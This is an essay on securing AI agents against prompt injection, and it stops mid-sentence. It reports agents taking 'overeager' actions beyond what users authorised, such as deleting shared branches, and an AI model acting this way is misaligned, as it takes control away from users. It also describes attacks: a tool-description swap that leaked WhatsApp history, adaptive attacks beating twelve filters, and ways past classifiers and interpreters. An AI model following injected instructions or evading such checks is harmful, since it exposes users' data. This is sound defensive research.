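In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that a tool's description can change after a user approves it, using an agent connected to WhatsApp. The company's tool had a harmless description when the user approved it, then replaced it with one containing hidden instructions. These made the agent send the user's message history to the attacker through the legitimate WhatsApp connection.

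Tool descriptions are part of the model's context, so a malicious tool doesn't need permission to read messages if its description can get the model to use another tool that has that permission. The harness could store a fingerprint of the approved description and ask the user to approve it again if it changes. This deterministic control is useful, but a remote tool can keep the same description and change what it returns or what it does with the data it receives.

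Anthropic advises people to try unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first. That would expose a tool that misbehaves immediately, but not one that changes a month later.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most permission prompts with a model's decisions. Tools that only read or search run immediately, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which first runs a quick check with instructions to block if in doubt. If that check blocks the action, the classifier runs a longer one that can reverse the block.

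The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward approval. It removed the tool results because injected text usually arrives in them. If the agent tries to follow an instruction in a file to send passwords to a web address, the classifier can, without the file, still compare the tool call with the user's messages, which contain no such request.

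When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
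| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for instance by deleting a project's shared branches when asked to "clean up old branches". Reconsidering each block made the classifier about 20 times less likely to stop harmless work, but also made it miss more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, or about nine misses.

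In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Ambiguous requests should therefore be especially difficult, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on them. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 scenarios about routine jobs such as restarting a service. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

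The rates BestHub reports imply that 51 of those 115 actions never reached the classifier, which doesn't check edits inside the project. It examined the other 64 and allowed them. The 81% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because Ji and colleagues designed their requests to be unclear, while Anthropic collected its cases from employees' sessions. Neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often users give vague instructions.

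Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added categories of action that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside. A model still decides whether an action belongs to one of these categories, so the rules are not absolute.

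Anthropic looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The lower rate with auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different things.

Agents also do more work in auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. More work creates more chances for mistakes, but if auto mode really catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%, 25% more work would cancel only a small part of the gain.

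Anthropic's engineers recommend auto mode for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, not as a replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans the following week. The published safety data for auto mode come from Claude Code, so they don't directly show how well it handles tasks such as email.

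### Filters and training against injection

An injection classifier is a model, often a small one, that estimates whether incoming text contains an attack. The harness can then remove the text or warn the agent. Auto mode warns the agent to treat the content with suspicion and return to what the user asked for.

Developers also train the agent's own model to resist injected instructions by showing it many examples and teaching it to continue with the user's task. A related method, the instruction hierarchy, trains the model to give more weight to instructions from its maker and user than to text from a web page or email.

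Both methods depend on recognizing an attack in text that may look ordinary. "Please send me the signed contract" could come from a client or a thief. Emails are full of legitimate requests like this, so a filter strict enough to stop every such sentence would make the email assistant useless.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cautions against comparing the published results of different injection defences, because the defences intervene at different points. A more serious problem is that researchers often test a defence only with attacks that existed before it.

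### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

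One of their methods used a language model to write injected texts. The researchers tried each text on the defended agent, and another model scored how close the attack came to succeeding. The attacking model then used the scores and the agent's responses to improve the texts. It could make up to 800 attempts per task, but when it succeeded, it often needed far fewer.

Seven of the 12 defences can go around an existing agent. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that contain injections:

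| Defence | Method | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate trusted from untrusted | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
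| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Switching the agent off would stop even more attacks, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of how many tasks the agent still completes.

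MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text. Attackers who knew this wrote instructions that applied only when the agent wasn't summarising, and in one test raised their success rate from 76% to 95%.

Three more of the defences rely on training. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against MetaSecAlign was 2%, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in every case the researchers tried. Of the last two defences, RPO, a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks, let through 96% to 98% of attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key, and the researchers got past it in every case.

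A perfect score against fixed attacks can be misleading. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of cases. A separate competition had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare people with their automated search, people succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%.

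These tests assume a capable attacker with plenty of feedback. In the classifier tests, for example, the automated attacker saw the classifier's confidence score. A stranger writing to somebody's email assistant wouldn't see that score. But if anyone can buy the same assistant, the stranger can practise on a private copy and send the victim only an attack that worked there.

Filters do force attackers to make more attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues think such filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks but are only a limited part of a defence. A filter may help a lot if an operator expects mostly copied attacks, but it should help much less if the data is valuable enough for an expert to spend a day trying to get it.

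### One attempt and a hundred

Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and in about 5% to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt were independent and had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

*1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%*

Rounding alone could explain the difference between 9.5% and the reported figure. A true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 5.8% of the time.

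Another explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 92% of the scenarios are immune and each attempt on the other 8% has a 1.25% chance of success. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1%. But after 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 72% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 5.7% overall. Repeated attempts also add little if they are so similar that when one fails, the rest probably will too.

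Learning works in the opposite direction, because attackers who improve after each failure should do better than the formula predicts. If they learned much, something else must have held the total down. Anthropic's post doesn't give results for each scenario, so nobody can tell from it which of these effects mattered most.

The risk also depends on who is making the attempts. If each hostile email has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent emails a year would produce one success on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. But once an attacker finds wording that works, later attempts are no longer independent. An attacker who finds a prompt as reliable as the one in Anthropic's phishing exercise can send it to everyone who uses the same assistant, and the 0.1% average then understates the risk to those users.

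### Newer models and a perfect score

Some newer models do better. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its actions, and 19.03% succeeded when it had full access and no reviewer.

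The reviewer therefore stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is a poor measure of how much auto mode protects Claude, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on them succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

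Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and used them unchanged on the tested models. The test therefore measures how well those models resist unfamiliar attacks, but not how well they would resist someone who adapted the attacks to each target, as Nasr and colleagues did. After the test, OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the result.

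Willison (2026) quoted a remark that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". He wrote that he would love to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026 and hoped to be proved wrong. One attack he had in mind was a malicious software package that tells the agent how to run its tests. Packages normally include such instructions, so they are hard for a filter to reject.

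### Residual risk and the case for layers

The NCSC thinks injection may never be fully fixed because of how models receive text, so even a perfect test score wouldn't change its view. Anthropic agrees that defences in the model "will never be 100% effective", and argues for combining them with other defences so that an attack has to get past all of them.

Layering defenses can help a lot if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 10% still do, and the second filter adds expense and makes people more confident without stopping any more attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, so multiplying the miss rates from separate tests can make a system look far safer than it is.

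Auto mode's design makes shared failures less likely. One layer examines the text the agent reads, and the other examines the agent's actions without seeing that text. An attacker has to disguise the instruction from the first layer and also get the agent to take an action that the second layer mistakes for what the user wanted. That is probably much harder than fooling two classifiers that read the same email.

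An injection may still get past the classifier when the user's request is broad. If the user tells the email assistant to "answer anything urgent", a reply to a stranger with a document attached may look like what the user asked for. The classifier could reasonably object if the document were a tax return, but a price list or a draft contract would be harder to tell from ordinary business.

The NCSC and the developers therefore disagree more about how much to entrust to an agent than about whether some attacks will succeed. Suppose filters reduce successful attacks on the email assistant from ten a year to one. That would be an excellent result for a user whose mailbox holds newsletters and meeting requests. But an accountant whose assistant can access 500 clients' tax returns could lose all of them in that one attack.

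## Can an agent be built so that untrusted text cannot direct it?

To protect the accountant's clients from even one successful attack, the maker needs a design in which a stranger's text can't direct the agent, however well it is written. A language model lacks the separate channel for data that parameterised queries give a database. But the maker can use two models, show the untrusted text to only one of them, and use ordinary code to control what passes between them.

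### Six patterns with one principle

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle behind these designs. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings, such as sending or deleting a file. The design doesn't depend on recognising attacks, because it treats everything from an untrusted source as a possible attack. The email assistant breaks this rule because the model that reads a stranger's message also proposes the next tool call.

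Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent meant for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees as long as it depends on current language models. They describe six patterns that give up some of that generality:

- *Action-selector:* The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions. It may not see the results, so nothing in them can influence it.
- *Plan-then-execute:* The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. It may not add or replace a call afterwards.
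- *Map-reduce:* A separate model reads each document and returns something restricted, such as "yes" or "no", which another step combines. These models may not take harmful actions, and no document may affect how the agent reads another.
- *Dual LLM:* One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text. The planner may not see that text, and the reader may not use tools.
- *Code-then-execute:* The model writes a complete program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted data. The data may not change the program.
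- *Context-minimisation:* The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. The request may not influence the wording of the answer, which helps when the user is the attacker.

These designs restrict an attacker to different degrees. Suppose the user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, an attacker can get a hostile file sent as an invoice, but can't make the agent send anything else. Plan-then-execute restricts the attacker less. If the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to the boss, an attacker who plants a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but can rewrite the whole message.

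### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined one. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and keeps untrusted text in named variables.

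If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller does so and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
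5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller puts the actual summary on the user's screen.

An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out. The summary might repeat the instruction, so the privileged model never reads the summary either. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

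Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The controller also has to restrict links and images in what it displays, because they can leak data. Even then, an attacker might use a summary to persuade the user to copy data to the attacker's site.

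Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a different flaw, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and an attacker who has written in them can make it return a different address. The controller then sends the document to the attacker.

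### CaMeL and the stranger's email

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind designed CaMeL to close this gap. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and passes untrusted text to a quarantined model when the program requires it.

The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, a policy, which is a small piece of ordinary code, checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

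The designers call these tags capabilities. They address the same problem as Hardy's tickets, though they aren't tickets themselves. CaMeL's interpreter can determine whose words led to a tool call because it always keeps the user's request separate from the stranger's email.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the budget to the address Maria gave in hers. A stranger has also written that morning. The stranger's message claims that Maria's address has changed, asks for the user's tax return, and adds that any summary should report that nothing needs attention. The privileged model might write this program:

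```
messages = get_emails(day="today")
summary  = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", messages)
show_user(summary)
address  = ask_quarantined("Which address did Maria give?",
                           messages, format="email address")
budget   = open_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The stranger's attempt to steal the tax return fails because the privileged model wrote the program from the user's request alone, before the assistant opened any messages. The stranger had no chance to add a line that opens the tax return.

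The interpreter fetches the messages and tags each with its sender. Suppose the quarantined model then reads them and does everything the stranger wants. It writes that nothing needs attention, and the interpreter displays this. When the program requests Maria's address, the quarantined model returns the stranger's. The interpreter tags that address as derived from all the morning's messages.

The last line would now send the budget to the stranger. Before the interpreter runs it, the policy checks the recipient. The address came from untrusted email and isn't in the user's address book, so the policy denies the call or asks the user to approve it. This check protects the budget, and Dual LLM lacks it. The check would also stop a call that used a genuine new address from Maria, since both addresses came from the same messages and carry the same tags.

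The false summary still reaches the user, who may miss a deadline if Maria's message included one. CaMeL can't prevent this, because the program was supposed to show the user a summary and a model had to write it.

CaMeL passes the compromised-model test for the quarantined model. Even if an attacker controls that model completely, a stranger's email can't make the assistant open a file the user didn't ask for or send anything to an address the policy forbids. But the design depends on the privileged model staying uncompromised, and protects it by controlling what it reads. If the user pastes in an attacker's text, as the employee did in Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attacker can write the plan, leaving only the policies to block harmful actions. Hidden instructions in a tool's description could also reach the privileged model.

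### Labels that spread

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), tracks data in a similar way but lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the agent derives new data from old, it combines the labels cautiously. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, even if the other sources were trusted. The permitted readers are those who could already read every source:

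*{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}*

If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and David may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules then cover most tool calls. The first permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second permits the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. The second rule doesn't stop an injection by itself, but it limits the damage because a hijacked agent still can't send a document to anyone who wasn't allowed to see it.

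Once an ordinary agent with these labels reads one email, its whole context is untrusted, and the rules block every consequential action from then on. FIDES therefore hides untrusted tool results in variables, much as Dual LLM does. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

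A quarantined model's answers can also be restricted to a fixed format, which the label records. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. Neither can hold an instruction like "send the tax return to this address", so a policy can let the planner act on such answers. If the user asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar whenever somebody requests one, the planner needs only a "yes" to continue. A quarantined model can then extract the time and place into a variable for the calendar tool.

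### Letting numbers and choices across

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) build agents whose quarantined model may send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They also limit how many values it can send at once, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

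They tested three agents. One shops online, where an attacker can write a product review. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. Another arranges meetings by email, and its quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots. The third fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category of bug, the numbers of the suspicious files and the relevant line numbers.

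| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each test used one fixed attack text, so the results would be weak evidence that a filter works. This limitation matters less for this design because the channel carries only numbers and approved choices, so attack text cannot pass through it, however it is worded.

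How much performance the agent loses depends on how much of the task fits through the channel. A time slot can become a choice from a list without losing anything, but a bug report loses its explanation of what went wrong, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs without it. Developers also have to find a suitable format for each job, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one for bug fixing.

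An attacker can still supply false information in the allowed format. A hostile review can get a product scored zero, and a hostile bug report can point to the wrong file. The scheduling agent also copies a description of the meeting from the other person's email into the user's calendar, without the privileged model reading it. If another agent later trusts everything in the user's calendar, it could follow an instruction in that description. The "untrusted" label therefore has to stay with the text wherever it is copied.

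### The price in completed tasks

Researchers usually measure these designs on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. Its 97 user tasks cover a workspace with email and a calendar, travel booking, banking, and the chat service Slack. AgentDojo pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests.

The CaMeL paper reported that its system completed 77% of the 97 tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). That is about seven fewer tasks. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so a job that cost ten cents in model fees would cost about 28 cents.

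Microsoft's results for FIDES show a larger loss. These are for GPT-4o, an older model, and the completion rates are from runs without an attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, policies off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
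| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. That is the right comparison for an operator who has already decided to enforce those policies. For an operator moving from an unprotected agent to FIDES, the simple average of the completion rates in the four settings would fall from 84% to 50%. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

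The zeros mean that no attack broke FIDES's policies, but some attacks may still have done things a user would dislike. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded those where the policy had blocked the action, the policy had permitted it, or the attack had changed only some text.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks turned on. They have built a competing system, but the result is plausible because banking tasks are a poor fit for this kind of design. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of them as tasks in which the agent can't know its next step until it has read some data, compared with 5% in the workspace setting. An operator should therefore measure the drop in completed tasks on the agent's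 own work, since an average over AgentDojo could be far off in either direction.

### Fewer approvals

Comparisons like these may be unfair to the protected agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial agents usually ask a person before doing anything consequential. An unprotected agent on AgentDojo never has to ask, while FIDES fails any task it can't finish without permission.

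Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore counted how often each agent would need a person. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks on its own. FIDES completed 50.1%, because it asks only when a call would break a policy. Over all the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

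Their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of the tasks without help. It runs on FIDES, but its planner also knows the policies, so it can avoid reading something that would later block it. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again.

This saves nine interruptions but makes the remaining one much more important. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people catch every attack they are asked about, but the testers in Anthropic's study missed most of them. A user who endorses an email without noticing its eleventh job gives a stranger the authority that the design was meant to withhold. To endorse an email safely, the user would have to see all of its text, including any part that an email program normally hides.

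### Labels and policies that people have to get right

The interpreter enforces its policy even if the policy is bad. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has enough trouble thinking such policies through himself, so he hopes for well-chosen defaults.

Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues warn that if somebody forgets to label data in FIDES, it counts as trusted. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would count as untrusted. The maker of an email assistant might label message bodies as untrusted but forget attachment names, and an attacker could then put an instruction in a file name.

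The AgentDojo results don't test this kind of mistake. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but an operator doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

Some policies cover a whole job rather than a single tool call. For example, a company's security team might require its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so it has no natural way to express such a rule. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a simplified model of every path it could take, then checks the rules against that model before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and rewrites the program. This catches violations before the job starts rather than at its last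 step, but the simplification sometimes causes the check to reject a safe program.

### When the email decides what happens next

The request to go through the morning's messages and answer anything urgent is harder than the one about Maria's budget. Nobody can list all the steps in advance, because the steps depend on what the messages contain. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these designs, since nobody has a principled account of which of them can be made secure.

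Restricted answers and labels can handle part of the request. The assistant could give each message to a separate quarantined model, which returns only the message's type and whether it is urgent. A stranger can get a message marked as urgent, but gains little more than a reply.

If a stranger asks a simple question, a quarantined model can draft the reply from the stranger's message alone. The stranger was already allowed to read everything that went into the draft, so the reader rule permits the assistant to send it. If the reply also needs a figure from a private spreadsheet, the stranger isn't allowed to read all of its sources, so the assistant has to ask the user or leave the message unanswered. A careful human assistant would probably ask at that point too.

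Other requests, such as "Read this file and do what it says", can't be divided like this because they give authority to whoever wrote the file. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have this form, and FIDES fails them by design. A user who wants an agent to carry out such a task has to decide to trust the file, whatever the agent's architecture.

### Attacks that leave the plan alone

An attacker who can't change an agent's plan can still feed the agent false data. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes a quarantined model return an empty summary. A policy can require trusted data for an argument such as a payment amount or a bank account, but a summary of untrusted email has no trusted source, so a policy can't require it to be trustworthy.

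False data can also decide which part of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduces the term "branch steering" for attacks that trigger a harmful branch the plan already contains. Suppose the user tells the email assistant to send the contract to a client if the client's email accepts the price, and to cancel the order otherwise. A forged message can make the assistant cancel the order, even though every step in the plan came from the user.

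The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. A policy for "send email" can check the recipient, but the effect of "click at this position" depends on what is on the screen, which may be a web page the attacker controls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* therefore describes policies on single actions as difficult to apply to such agents.

Makers can reduce the risk by keeping irreversible actions out of branches that depend on untrusted data. For example, the assistant could draft the cancellation for the user to send.

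### Leaks through the interpreter

Even a correct policy can fail if the interpreter loses track of a value. Garby and colleagues describe two such gaps in CaMeL, one of which involves a step that the program skips. In a simplified version, a program sets a note to "rich", then erases it if the user's secret bank balance is below some threshold. If the balance is high, the program never touches the note again, so the interpreter doesn't mark it as depending on the balance. A later line can send an email if the note still reads "rich", and the policy allows it because the note carries no such mark. The recipient can then infer that the balance is not below the threshold.

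The other gap is in the ordinary code around the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, this code lets the agent try again, and nothing tracks what each refusal reveals. One refusal may reveal a single bit, such as whether the balance is over $10,000, so an attacker who can cause many attempts could recover the whole balance.

Both leaks require a program with a particular structure, and in CaMeL the attacker doesn't write the program, so the leaks are probably harder to exploit than an ordinary injection. But they mean CaMeL's protection against theft has exceptions that don't appear in its policies. FIDES has a similar limit, which Costa and colleagues accept deliberately. It tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls.

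Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks with its protection on as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proof means that operators don't have to take the interpreter's tracking on trust, but it can't show that the policy they run is the right one.

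### An adaptive test in June 2026

Filters looked strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with knowledge of how they worked. Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences outside the model, which they call out-of-band, could have the same weakness, because researchers have mostly tested them with fixed attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on one such defence, Progent.

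Unlike CaMeL, Progent uses a single model to read untrusted text and propose tool calls, and ordinary code checks each call against a list of rules. But a language model writes the rules for each task, and in the default configuration it can loosen them in response to what the tools return. Narisetty and colleagues targeted the rule-writing model with injected text that presented the theft as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the permitted actions.

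They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both the agent and the rule writer, and took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. They ran everything three times:

| Setting | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

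The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one, which is encouraging because most of the filters failed such tests. But Narisetty and colleagues think their attack may have been weak. The polite wording meant to fool the rule writer probably also made the agent less likely to obey. They also wrote the attack by hand, without the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used. The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the agent ignored those attacks even without it.

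Progent also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe, the company behind it, builds security tools of this kind. It also covers only Progent, which in this configuration fails the compromised-model test because a model that an attacker has fooled can loosen the rules. The result therefore doesn't show how CaMeL or FIDES would fare. To attack those designs, an adaptive attacker would have to look for a mislabelled field, a harmful branch or a leak in the interpreter, and nobody has yet published an independent attack on them as thorough as the one on filters.

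### Adoption by late 2026

Public evidence suggests that few products had adopted these designs by February 2026. Kolluri and colleagues wrote that month that agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub's Copilot relied on a human to confirm consequential actions. GitHub's chat assistant in one code editor could read on its own but asked before using other tools. The published results for CaMeL, FIDES and type-directed separation come from research systems. Some makers may have introduced similar protections since February, or use them without saying so.

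Anthropic took a different approach in October, when it made auto mode the default in most of its apps. Like a privileged model, auto mode's classifier never sees tool results, but the agent that proposes the actions still reads everything.

The work of adopting these defenses is one likely reason for the slow uptake. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL requires a maker to rewrite the agent and FIDES requires a new planner, while Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. The loss of some tasks may matter more, because users notice at once when an assistant refuses a job that a competitor's would do, but not when a defense prevents a theft.

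A maker doesn't have to convert the whole product, though. The accountant's assistant could use a separated design for email from outside the firm and an ordinary agent for documents the accountant wrote. It would be somewhat less convenient for clients' messages, and the maker would have to ensure that no unlabeled text from those messages reached the ordinary agent.

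## What access and default settings should an agent ship with?

A maker who keeps an ordinary agent for some of the work can still limit the damage a hijacked model does by restricting what the agent can access. The accountant's assistant might have one login that opens all 500 clients' files, or it might get access to a single client's folder when the accountant starts work on that client. If each stolen tax return costs $1,000, a successful attack could cost $500,000 with the shared login and $1,000 with single-folder access, though the attack is equally likely to succeed in both cases.

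### Access for one task

Programs usually identify themselves to a service with a credential, such as a password or an API key. A long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, according to NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026). But the key gives broad access and works for anyone who obtains it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A maker can use tokens instead, which are credentials that cover only certain actions and soon expire. Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to email a client called Lee his draft return. A careful design might handle the request like this:

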